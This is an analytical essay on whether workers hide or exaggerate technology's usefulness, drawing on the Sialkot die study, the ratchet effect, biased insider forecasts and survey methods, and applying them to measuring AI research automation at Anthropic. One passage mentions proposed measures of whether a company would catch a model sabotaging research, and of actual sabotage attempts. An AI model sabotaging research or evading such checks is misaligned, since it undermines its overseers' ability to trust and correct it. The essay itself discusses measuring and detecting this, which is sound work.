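In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms. They gave $300 in cash to another 18, to test whether a lack of money was the obstacle, and nothing to 79 more. The cutter at each of the 35 firms tried the die until he got 272 pentagons from a sheet, which took at most three sheets. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

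When the researchers asked why, ten of the 18 firms that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling. But one firm that had received nothing bought 32 of the new dies. It was among the largest in the city and paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus instead of a piece rate.

### Paying workers to show what the die could do

In September 2013 the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still making balls into groups of 16 and 15. They reminded every firm of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. At the group of 15, they also explained to each owner why a worker paid by the piece might play down the die's benefits. They then offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120 at each of these firms, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die. Printers, who put logos on the panels, had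 to adapt to the new layout. The cutter had to get 272 pentagons from a sheet within three minutes.

Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 that were offered payments had adopted it, and none of the other 13 had. One firm in the group not offered payments adopted it in the following six months.

The researchers' field notes describe a cutter who misled an owner about the new die. The owner believed it gave only two to four extra pentagons per sheet, but the cutter told the researchers privately that he could get 10 to 12. When the owner came in and asked him directly, the cutter answered, "only 2 to 4 extra panels". The owner then asked him to cut a sheet on the spot, and he produced 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes. The firm later adopted the die. At another firm, the cutter turned down the payment. He expected no reward from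 the owner for the extra panels and said the money was "not worth all the tensions in future".

We don't know how many cutters behaved like this, because the team witnessed only a few such conversations. In a later survey, ten of 22 owners said they had consulted their head cutter about the die. All three owners whose cutter recommended the die adopted it, while four of the six whose cutter advised against it did not.

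The result of the second experiment also depends on a few firms. If the payments made no difference and five of the 26 firms were going to adopt the die anyway, the chance that all five would be in the payment group is about 2%. If we include the firm that adopted later, the chance of a split at least as lopsided as five to one is about 8%. Atkin and colleagues ran more careful tests that allowed for how they had grouped the firms, and similarly found a clear effect after six months and a borderline one after a year.

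Even if the effect is real, the payments may not have caused all of it. Owners in that group also heard why their cutters might mislead them, and some may have responded by watching the cutting themselves. Atkin and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first was that the money, about $320 per firm, worked only by covering part of the cost of switching. They calculated that, unless owners initially thought the die had almost no chance of working, a subsidy of this size would have raised adoption by at most 10 percentage points, compared with the 32 they observed. The second was that the visits reminded owners of the die, but the other group was reminded too, and none of its firms adopted the die in the first six months.

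Sialkot's cutters had accepted an earlier tool that saved labor. In 1994, firms there began to replace a die that cut one pentagon at a time with one that cut two, and cutters on piece rates could earn more with it. Of 24 firms, 23 reported no resistance from cutters, and all 14 owners who could recall the timing said they had adopted the die within six months of hearing about it. These are memories of events 20 years earlier, but the contrast with the leather-saving die is large. The cutters seem to have cared more about their pay than about how much labor a ball required, since they accepted a die that did part of their work and resisted one that slowed them down.

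This also explains why owners kept asking cutters for advice despite the conflict of interest. Owner and cutter both want to reject a useless die, and both want a faster one. They disagree only about a die that saves leather but slows the cutter down. An owner who expects most new dies to be useless or faster therefore does well to follow the cutter's advice, and is misled only in the rare case where they disagree. Atkin and colleagues modeled this using Crawford and Sobel's theory of advice from experts who have a stake in the decision.

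The Sialkot case is therefore good evidence that people hide technology that cuts their pay, but not that they hide technology that could replace them. Neither die threatened the cutters' jobs, and the researchers expected the newer one to slightly increase demand for skilled cutters.

### The ratchet effect

Workers on piece rates have also hidden faster ways of working, because they expected their employer to demand more output or pay less for each piece. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Good performance leads to higher targets later, which can give workers a reason to perform below their ability.

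Suppose a machinist makes 100 parts in an eight-hour day at $2 each, and discovers a method that would let her make 150 with no more effort. If she uses it openly, she earns an extra $100 a day until the firm notices. Say this takes 20 working days, and the firm then cuts the rate so that 150 parts earn what 100 used to. She has gained $2,000, but from then on she must make 150 parts for her old wage. If she hides the method, she can make her usual 100 parts in 5 hours and 20 minutes and rest for the remainder of the day, which gives her 640 hours of rest over a year of 240 working days. She is better off hiding the method if an hour of rest is worth more than about $3 to her, far less than the $25 an hour she earns. The firm will continue to record 100 parts as a full day's work.

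Observers found workers holding back output long before economists had a theory of it. Mathewson (1931), in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, described the practice among workers who had no union to coordinate them. At about the same time, researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago watched 14 men assemble telephone switching equipment in what became known as the bank wiring room. The men had an informal understanding of what counted as a day's work and put pressure on anyone who did much more. They also adjusted the output they reported so that good days and bad days looked alike. It was the Depression, and they could reasonably fear layoffs as well as cuts to their pay rates.

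The sociologist Donald Roy worked in a piecework machine shop in the 1940s and reported in 1952 that the men there restricted output every day. On well-paid jobs they stopped at an unofficial ceiling, because they thought management would cut the rate if they earned more. They dawdled on badly paid jobs, because even hard work would earn them little more than the guaranteed hourly wage. Their fear of rate cuts had some basis. *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1942) attributed much of workers' distrust of incentive pay to their experience of rate cuts and speed-ups.

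In the classic studies, researchers observed workers in person, but the groups were small and there was no comparison with workers who had nothing to fear. Laboratory experiments can include that comparison. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found that participants held back output substantially when there was no competition in the labor market. The effect nearly disappeared with competition, whether market conditions favored the firms or the workers. In another experiment, *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), participants did a real task for pay, and the effect returned when they could talk to each other.

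However, competition may not help with every kind of secret. *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (Carmichael and Macleod, 2000) concludes that in a competitive environment firms will inevitably cut piece rates, and workers will inevitably keep good ideas to themselves. The two results may differ because the workers are hiding different things. If a firm exploits a worker with unusual ability, she can take that ability to another employer. A better method gives her less protection, because once the firm knows it, it can hire someone else to use it at a lower rate. Macleod and Kenemoto make a similar distinction in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers*. They show that competition for experienced workers makes efficient piece rates possible when workers hide their ability, and contrast this with an earlier result by the economist Robert Gibbons, in which no piece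 rate is efficient if the firm can't see how difficult the job is.

### Promises that make people share ideas

Carmichael and Macleod find exceptions in nineteenth-century English cotton spinning and at Lincoln Electric, an Ohio welding equipment maker. Lincoln Electric committed to keeping its piece rates unchanged, so a worker who found a faster method could keep the extra earnings.

A fixed rate protects a worker's pay for each part, but not the worker's job. Suppose ten workers adopt a method that raises their output by 50%, and the firm's orders don't grow. Seven workers can now do all the work, and the firm could dismiss the other three without changing the rate. Workers who foresee this have a reason to keep the method secret, unless they have a job guarantee. Lincoln Electric also promised its long-serving employees that it would not lay them off for lack of work.

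A company growing as fast as Anthropic can make such a promise at little expense, because it can easily find other work for an engineer who has automated her own job. The promise is harder to believe over a longer period, because researchers who expect AI to do all of their work within a few years will have little faith in a guarantee from the company trying to bring this about. Equity that they keep after leaving may reassure them more, because it pays out whether or not their jobs survive.

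### Employees who hide their use of AI

More recently, some people have used AI for their work without telling their colleagues, which would make a survey underestimate AI use.

Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 people about AI at work, for 10 to 15 minutes each. The main group was 1,000 people in a wide range of occupations, recruited through online platforms for paid tasks, and 69% of them mentioned a social stigma against using AI at work. One of them, a fact-checker who had kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, told Claude, "I don't tell anyone my process." In a separate group of 125 people in creative professions, 70% mentioned trying to manage how their peers judged them.

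These percentages don't measure how many people conceal their use of AI, because someone can mention a stigma without hiding anything or feeling the stigma personally. Claude also adapted the conversation to each person, so there was no single question that everyone answered, and a second AI tool then sorted the transcripts into themes. The interviews do show that some people hide their use of AI and that many know of a reason to do so.

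People may also describe their use of AI in a flattering way without hiding it. In the interviews, 65% said AI mainly worked alongside them, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude were more evenly divided, with 47% of tasks in the first category and 49% in the second. We would expect this difference if people preferred to think of themselves as in charge. But Anthropic points out that the records came from different people from those interviewed, and that they may have reworked Claude's output afterwards.

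Employees at an AI company are probably more embarrassed to use AI too little than to use it at all, as Meta's leaderboard of AI use suggests. The fact-checker underreported AI use to look good to colleagues who disliked AI, and the same motive would lead people to overreport it in an office full of enthusiasts.

### Are AI researchers in the cutters' position?

Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers on the Sialkot study, told Columbia Business School that to get truthful information from workers about new technologies, "you may need to make sure that workers share in the benefits". The NBER (2015), an American economic research organization, makes the same point in its summary of the study and adds that workers must find the promise of a share credible. By this standard, AI researchers have much less reason to hide what AI can do than the cutters had to hide what the die could do, because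 most AI researchers own part of their company, while the cutters received none of the money that the die saved.

Equity only weakly rewards an employee for revealing any one thing, though. At Anthropic's listing price, an employee with $10 million in shares owned about one part in 150,000 of the company. If she reveals a way to automate her job, her shares gain about $67 if it is worth $10 million to Anthropic, and about $6,700 if it is worth $1 billion. By comparison, the cutters were offered a month's pay for a single demonstration. So equity gives researchers a general reason to want the company's AI to succeed, and a large stake in any news that moves the share price, but it might not outweigh what they could personally lose by admitting that a model can now do the part of the job they are valued for.

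Most AI researchers draw a salary, like the cutters at the large firm that bought 32 dies, so a tool that slows them down for a month doesn't reduce their pay. The ratchet effect could still affect them through performance reviews. If an engineer reports working four times as fast, her manager may start to expect four times as much, which would give her a reason to understate her uplift. The high estimates in Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that few people there reason this way, or that their enthusiasm outweighs this concern.

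The other large difference is that AI researchers are more enthusiastic about the technology. The cutters in Sialkot had no part in designing the die, which outsiders brought to them. AI researchers build the models themselves, many joined a company whose purpose is to make such models more capable, and some are proud of the result. When Anthropic's employees misjudged Claude Mythos Preview's contributions to research, they mostly gave it too much credit, a mistake the cutters probably would not have made about the die.

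Outside offers partly protect AI researchers too. A brilliant researcher has little reason to hide her talent, because she can take it to a rival. But if her job has become easy because Claude does most of it, she has nothing extra to offer a rival, whose own models can probably do the work as well. Competition between employers does least to bring out this kind of secret, which is about the work rather than the worker.

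Workers at an AI company would find it harder to hide a useful technology than workers in a small workshop. The median firm in Sialkot had about two cutters, so an owner who wanted a second opinion had almost nobody to ask. At Anthropic, thousands of people, including many managers, use the same models. Once one person shows colleagues how to automate a task, the others who do that task can no longer hide that it can be automated. The company can also check what its staff's AI agents did, how much code they wrote and how much computing power they used.

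Even with plentiful records of AI use, a manager has no simple test of how much of a researcher's job a model could do. In Sialkot, anyone could test the die by counting pentagons for three minutes, and most owners still didn't adopt it, though they had access to a demonstration from the start. Records of AI use cover only the tasks that people chose to hand over. Without lying or deleting anything, a researcher who wants to remain necessary can keep choosing the experiments herself and never ask the model to try, as many of Anthropic's interviewees did with high-level design in 2025. The logs would look the same whether she was protecting her position or had good reason to think that the model would do the work badly.

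Some people in the AI industry are closer to the cutters' position than Anthropic's senior researchers are. Contractors often have no equity, and recent hires may lose theirs if they are dismissed before it vests. Staff at Meta have already seen colleagues laid off. If anyone in the industry is hiding technology, it is most likely people like these, and a company that surveys mainly its long-serving researchers would miss it.

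## Do insiders in other industries overstate progress they profit from?

The cutters in Sialkot had a reason to make a new technology look worse than it was. Many AI researchers have the opposite incentive, because they own shares that could rise if their technology looks better. There are studies of four groups of insiders who gain from good news: Google employees, stock analysts, drug companies and promoters of public works. All four tended to give estimates that were too favorable. There is good evidence that self-interest was part of the reason among analysts and drug companies, but at Google inexperience and mood seem to explain much of the bias.

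### Google employees and their own deadlines

From April 2005 to September 2007, Google ran an internal prediction market in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. A bet paid out if the outcome it named happened, so its price showed how likely traders thought that outcome was. Nearly 1,500 employees took part, using play money that Google turned into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter.

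Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that prediction market prices overstated the chance of outcomes that were good for Google by about 10 percentage points. The gap was largest in markets with two possible outcomes, where the outcome better for Google traded at an average of 46%, but only about 20% of those trades paid off.

The bias came mainly from bets on the employees' own work. A draft of a later paper, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), put it at about 24 points for project deadlines. Traders showed no clear optimism about demand for Google's products and were somewhat too pessimistic about outside news. At Koch Industries, a basic materials company, 57 employees traded on outside events such as commodity prices and showed almost no bias.

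Employees may have bet on their own deadlines to impress managers, who could see the prices on the company's internal home page. The prizes were worth only $25 to $100 per active trader, so employees risked little money by betting to make a project look healthy. Members of a project team leaned toward optimism, but the effect was not statistically significant. Their friends leaned the same way by a similar amount, and that effect was significant. The friends might have bet as a favor to the team, or they might have heard only the team's account of the project.

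New employees were also more optimistic than longer-serving colleagues. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have mistaken goals for forecasts. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet only 65% of the time, so anyone who expected to meet all of them would have been too optimistic, even with no motive to exaggerate. Anthropic has also hired quickly, and its new employees could make similar mistakes about how soon a model will be able to do a job.

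Traders became more optimistic when Google's share price rose. A 2% increase, roughly a normal day's movement, raised the price of good outcomes by another 3 to 4 points, but the effect disappeared within about two days. Employees trying to protect the value of their shares would have had much the same reason to do so the following week. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think a change in mood is a more likely explanation. If so, a listed AI company could get higher estimates of uplift by surveying its staff just after its share price had jumped.

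The optimism was about 21 points at the start of the period and had disappeared by the end. Traders with good records bet against it and made money, while those who did badly tended to drop out. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that employees still had the same strategic reasons to be optimistic in 2007, so the improvement suggests inexperience had caused much of the bias. But skilled traders could also have corrected the prices while some colleagues kept betting on their own projects for selfish reasons.

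Some Google employees were certainly willing to bet against the company. For six quarters Google had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, as traders had expected. A senior manager joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google then changed its plans and filled the job the next quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases, at different companies, in which senior management had a prediction market shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. The managers may have had legitimate reasons, such as keeping inside information from spreading. Even so, these cases suggest that company interest can lead managers to suppress accurate forecasts after employees have made them.

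### Stock analysts and their next job

Stock analysts work for brokerage houses and forecast the earnings of the companies they cover. Optimistic forecasts benefit their employers, which make money when clients buy shares and in some cases also earn fees from the companies covered. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000 to examine whether optimism also helped the analysts' careers.

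Hong and Kubik ranked the analysts covering each stock by forecast accuracy and recorded whether each forecast was above the average of the other analysts' forecasts. They then combined three years of these results and looked at who moved to or from one of the ten most prestigious brokerage houses. This let them compare analysts who were about equally accurate but differed in optimism.

In a typical year, only 2.7% of experienced analysts at less prestigious houses moved up to a top one. The most optimistic tenth were about 90% more likely to move up than other analysts of similar accuracy, which would raise the chance to about 5%. Optimists already at a top house were 38% less likely to move down. Unusual pessimism had no significant effect on moves up or down.

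Accuracy also helped analysts' careers. The most accurate tenth were 41% more likely to move up, and the least accurate tenth were 62% more likely to move down. An analyst's forecasts are easy to check against the earnings companies publish, and clients have little use for forecasts that are often wrong.

That discipline weakened when the employer had more to gain. If an analyst's brokerage had recently taken a company public, inaccuracy hurt the analyst's career less and optimism helped it more, although these results were only borderline significant. Inaccuracy also hurt analysts' careers less during the stock boom of the late 1990s. AI companies are in a similar boom, so this may be a bad time to rely on reputation to keep their employees' estimates accurate.

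Hong and Kubik's results show that the industry rewarded optimists, but not that analysts became optimistic to get the reward. An analyst who was sincerely optimistic about technology stocks would have received the same promotion. An AI company could likewise end up with senior staff who overrate AI because it promoted the people most excited about it, even if nobody deliberately exaggerated.

*Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, by Horton, Serafeim and Wu, comes closer to isolating the motive by comparing the same analysts' forecasts for banks that might hire them and banks that probably wouldn't. Analysts' first forecasts of the year were relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic for possible employers, but not for the other banks. General optimism can't explain the difference between the banks or the change of direction during the year. A low final forecast is easier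 for a bank to beat, so both forecasts probably pleased its managers.

Analysts may also want better access to a company's managers. Ke and Yu (2006) conclude that analysts bias their forecasts to please managers and get private information from them. The pattern appeared even at brokerages with no investment banking business, and its effects on analysts' accuracy and job security were stronger where earnings were hard to predict. An outside evaluator who needs an AI company's permission to study its models could face similar pressure, even without owning any of its shares.

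For less experienced analysts, it may be safest to agree with everyone else. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that less experienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. A junior AI researcher who thinks a new model is much better or much worse than colleagues believe might therefore keep quiet.

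### Who pays for a drug trial

Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on the effects of industry funding in their 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or medical device were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked well (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies were favorable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be.

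Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

The usual signs of a badly run study did not explain the difference. Reviewers of medical research check, for example, whether a study assigned patients to treatments at random and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing. But a well-run trial can still make a drug look better than it is if the company compares it with a weak competitor. Companies may also choose to fund trials of better drugs.

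Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with both problems by comparing trials that tested the same combinations of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For instance, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs Oostrom studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was a sponsor.

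Most of this effect came from selective publication. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and the effect shrank when Oostrom included unpublished trials. It was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors chose patients, doses or trial lengths that favored their drugs, though they may have done so in ways that the data didn't record.

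There is also some evidence against widespread manipulation of the results themselves. In *Phacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani did not find a suspicious number of registered trials whose main result only just reached statistical significance.

This case is the most relevant of the four to how an AI company publishes its findings. Suppose Anthropic has 20 accurate accounts of how staff used a model, ten in which the model did well and ten in which it did badly. It could publish eight of the failures and two of the successes in a system card, or the reverse in material for investors. A reviewer who checked every published account would find no false ones in either document. The employees would have told the truth, and the company's interest would have affected only the choice of examples.

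### Errors or lies in public works

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl asked whether underestimates of the cost of railways, bridges and roads are mistakes or lies. They compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

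Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest cost estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and would have become more accurate with experience. They found no improvement in 70 years. A low estimate helps a project win approval, and by the time the true cost is known, it is usually too late to cancel. They concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation", or lying. They also cited interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which American transit planners admitted that they had adjusted forecasts to satisfy their superiors. These admissions are more direct evidence of motive than any pattern in the costs, but they come from a limited number of people.

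Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013 that honest estimates could produce a similar pattern if governments tend to choose projects that look cheap. Suppose every project will cost $100 million, and estimators are equally likely to say $80 million, $100 million or $120 million, so their estimates are right on average. If the government rejects the projects estimated at $120 million, half of those it builds will run 25% over budget and the other half will be on budget, for an average overrun of 12.5%. Experience won't remove this effect unless it makes individual estimates more precise.

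Selection could explain all of the overrun that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found only if the errors in the estimates were large. To produce an average overrun of 28% in this example, the low estimates would have to be $64 million, or 36% below the true cost. Errors of that size are possible for a new railway, but seem less likely for an ordinary road.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui made a different objection in 2018. They disputed the data and argued that measuring overruns from the decision to build was misleading, because projects often change a great deal before construction starts. If a city approves a line with ten stations and later decides to build twelve, the extra cost doesn't mean the first estimate was wrong. Flyvbjerg and several colleagues replied that the decision to build is the right starting point, because that is when officials rely on the estimate. Both sides have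 a point, since an early estimate can mislead the people who approve a project even if the estimator was honest and the plan changed later.

The evidence that estimators persistently tend to underestimate costs is therefore stronger than the evidence that most of them lie. Some clearly did lie, according to Wachs's interviews, but we can't tell from the cost data how many.

Selection could also help explain why the breakthroughs that Anthropic's staff credited to Mythos Preview looked smaller after investigation. Even if employees had judged the model correctly on average, they would mostly have reported the cases in which they overestimated it.

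### How similar are AI companies?

In all four cases, people had to estimate something uncertain and could be rewarded before anyone knew whether they were right. The checks on them were often weak, though analysts and Google's traders faced better ones than railway promoters did.

| Case | When the truth comes out | Reward available before then | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's deadlines | By the end of the quarter | A manager's good opinion | Colleagues who bet the other way |
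| Analysts' forecasts | Usually within a year | Trading commissions and goodwill from the company | A public record of past forecasts |
| Drug trials | After further trials, if anyone runs them | Approval and sales | Journal reviewers and trial registers |
| Public works | When the project is finished | Permission and money to build | Officials, who may also want the project |
| AI R&D automation | Perhaps never for uplift; within months for some forecasts | A higher share price, praise, or permission to release a model | Outside evaluators, who rely heavily on the company's evidence |

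The first condition holds more strongly for AI R&D automation than for any of the other cases. A railway's final cost is eventually known, but how fast research would have gone without AI will remain a guess. Ke and Yu's results suggest that people gain more from bias when the truth is hard to predict, and bias should be even safer when the truth never comes out.

Rewards also come early. Anthropic's employees can already sell some of their shares, and a manager can praise someone's use of AI the same day.

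However, insiders in other industries mostly knew which answer would benefit them financially, and AI researchers may not, because a finding that pleases investors could also lead to new safety requirements. The banking analysts changed the direction of their bias depending on what helped them at the time, and an AI company could similarly emphasize automation to investors and its limits to regulators. So we should be careful about assuming AI companies exaggerate just because drug companies do.

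METR has seen unpublished evidence from Anthropic and publicly corrected some of the company's claims. That is probably more scrutiny than many of the railways in Flyvbjerg's study received before approval. But there is no register of the surveys and internal tests that AI companies start, so outsiders can't tell how many go unpublished.

AI companies also lack most of what made Google's traders more accurate. Those traders answered clear questions, learned the results every quarter and could see whether they were good at forecasting. Anthropic has changed its questions between surveys and has published no record of how accurate individual employees' earlier answers were. An engineer who wrongly said in February 2026 that a model would replace a junior colleague within three months could have learned from that mistake in May only if someone had checked the prediction.

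## Which questions and measures leave less room for self-interest?

Employees can slant an answer most easily when the question is vague and nobody will check the reply. A company can easily fix part of this problem by rewriting vague survey questions. It can also count things, such as code or spending, instead of asking for opinions. Counting gives individual employees less influence over the result, but the company still chooses what to count, and people change their behavior once a count matters to them.

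### Better survey questions

METR's complaints about Anthropic's February survey suggest improvements such as neutral wording and answers in percentages. Percentages also let a company score its staff's forecasts using the Brier score, under which an honest forecast always has the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is the square of the forecast's distance from the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 30% chance that a model will pass a certain test by June. If the engineer says 30%, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 10% to sound reassuring raises it to 0.25.

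An answer can be scored only if someone can observe the result. That is possible for "Will this model finish, without help, eight of these ten tasks that we gave last year's new hires?" but not for "Could this model replace a junior colleague?"

It also helps to ask about specific kinds of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization GovAI, suggests separate questions about tasks such as debugging, experiment design and reviewing AI output, including how many hours a week AI saves on each. But it warns that such a survey can miss tasks that AI has taken over completely, because researchers may stop thinking of them as part of their job and report no saving.

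Anonymity makes follow-up difficult, so a company can put the clarifying questions in the form itself and have everyone state, for example, how much supervision they think a replacement may need. If it wants a second round, it should write the rules before seeing any answers, question everyone, and publish the original answers next to the revised ones. It should also decide beforehand how many yes answers would count against the model.

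Anonymity is hard to keep in small teams. To find out whether people's answers vary with what they stand to gain or lose, a survey has to record things like seniority and start date, and in a team of six those two facts may identify one person.

### Letting a coin answer for some people

Randomized response protects respondents even if their manager reads every form. Stanley Warner proposed the first version in 1965, and a simpler one uses a coin. Suppose a company asks 200 employees whether they have ever exaggerated how much AI helps them. Each person flips a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads says yes, whatever the truth, and anyone who gets tails answers honestly.

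About 100 people will say yes because of the coin. If 120 say yes altogether, about 20 of the 100 who answered honestly have exaggerated, so the company can estimate that 20% of its staff have:

share who exaggerated = 2 × share who said yes − 1

The company still can't tell which employees have exaggerated. If 40 of the 200 (20%) have, all 40 say yes however their coin lands. About 80 of the other 160 also say yes because of how their coin landed, so someone who said yes has only about a one in three chance of having exaggerated.

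The coin makes the estimate much less precise. With 200 people, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with less than six for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With 16 people, the size of Anthropic's February survey, the margin would be about 48 points. About one time in seven, fewer than eight of the 16 would say yes, which would make the estimated share negative.

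Randomized response also assumes that people follow the instructions. Some who get heads will still refuse to say yes to an embarrassing question. If ten of the 100 did so, the estimate would fall from 20% to 10%.

The coin protects only people who say yes, since anyone who follows the rules and says no has revealed their true answer. This is a problem at an AI company, where one manager may dislike hearing that AI is useless and another may dislike hearing that it can do the whole job. A die can protect both answers if people say yes when they roll a one, say no when they roll a six, and answer honestly on any other number.

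Like ordinary anonymity, neither version deters an employee who answers with the share price in mind. The coin also doubles that employee's influence, because one changed answer among 200 moves the estimate by one percentage point instead of half a point. The protection may also matter little in a close-knit team, where colleagues have heard each other's opinions of the model for weeks.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

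Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a method in 2004 that pays people for honesty even when nobody can check the truth. He called it the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People earn a second score for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

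Honesty pays because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose a company asks whether a new model can do a certain week-long job. Before trying it, everyone thinks it equally likely that the model will work for 60% of staff or for only 20%. Someone for whom it works now considers the higher figure more likely, and expects 50% of colleagues to say yes. Someone for whom it fails expects 33%. If everyone else answers honestly, the scores are:

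| | Say yes | Say no |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the model works for 60% of staff | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Score if it works for 20% | −0.59 | +0.24 |
| Expected score for someone for whom it worked | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Expected score for someone for whom it failed | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of people expect to do better by telling the truth. But this depends on assumptions that fit a small AI lab poorly. Respondents must begin with the same beliefs, but a lab employs both enthusiasts and skeptics. There must also be enough respondents that one person's answer hardly changes the share of people giving each answer, but in a group of 16 it changes that share by six percentage points.

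Respondents also need private information, but people at AI labs talk about new models constantly. If they all know that 60% of their colleagues would say yes, they will all predict 60%, and both answers will score zero. They could also agree on an answer beforehand. If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone else will, nobody loses anything.

The reward must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from overstating automation. In the earlier example of an employee with $10 million in equity, overstating automation in one answer was worth about $4,200. If the model failed for this employee, saying yes would lower the expected score by about 0.33, so the company would have to pay around $13,000 per point to make honesty the better choice.

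Even then, Prelec's method would reward only sincerity. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial sincerely but wrongly believed that AI was saving them time, and the method would have rewarded them for saying so.

### What can a company count instead?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI R&D automation and its effects on progress and human oversight. Two are staff surveys. The other 12 include tests of whether a company would catch a model that tried to sabotage research, and a count of actual sabotage attempts. The table covers the nine measures that are most useful for judging how far automation has gone, including the staff survey about major decisions.

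| Measure | Who would collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Companies, which already publish many | Tasks are tidier than real research, and models soon pass them all |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Companies or outside researchers | Expensive, and results depend on the tasks and the people's skill |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Companies, partly from existing training runs | Doesn't separate AI's contribution from people's |
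| AI's role in major decisions | Companies, by asking staff when they approve a decision; governments in confidence | Researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, using tracking software | Misses thinking away from the screen and raises privacy concerns |
| Number of researchers | Companies; outsiders from sites like LinkedIn | Can rise during automation if people are still needed for the rest |
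| How a company uses its computing power | Companies; outsiders from spending estimates; governments in confidence | Companies may sort their work into different categories |
| Computing's share of R&D spending | Companies; governments in confidence | Also rises with larger training runs |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Companies | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Spending figures leave an individual researcher the least room to skew the result, because companies already keep them for budgets and taxes, but they can still mislead about automation. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing power for research and $2 billion on staff, so computing makes up 80% of the total. If the company doubles its computing budget for larger training runs and automates nothing, that share rises to 89%. If instead AI takes over more of the work but a rising stock price doubles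 the cost of staff pay, including stock awards, the share falls to 67%.

Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures for this reason. A breakdown of the company's computing use would show whether the extra spending went to training runs or to AI agents doing research. But several of the measures would lag behind events, and they could miss the most important change. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, automating that last step might barely change the figures but greatly speed up progress.

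A company can also bias a count. Most of these figures would come from the companies, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention.

### The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says the lower figure is conservative, partly because its system for crediting code to Claude has gaps. Some of the remaining code also came from other automatic tools rather than people.

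Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

The two figures suggest that the 80% is indeed too low. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before, since some say they have stopped writing any. If they now write half as much by hand as in 2024 and Claude writes the rest, Claude's share is about 94%. Neither share measures the value of the extra code.

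Some of Anthropic's more striking figures combine a count with an opinion. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. Those figures are counts, but the claim that the work would have taken a person four years is an estimate by the engineer who supervised it. The company says the work would not otherwise have happened.

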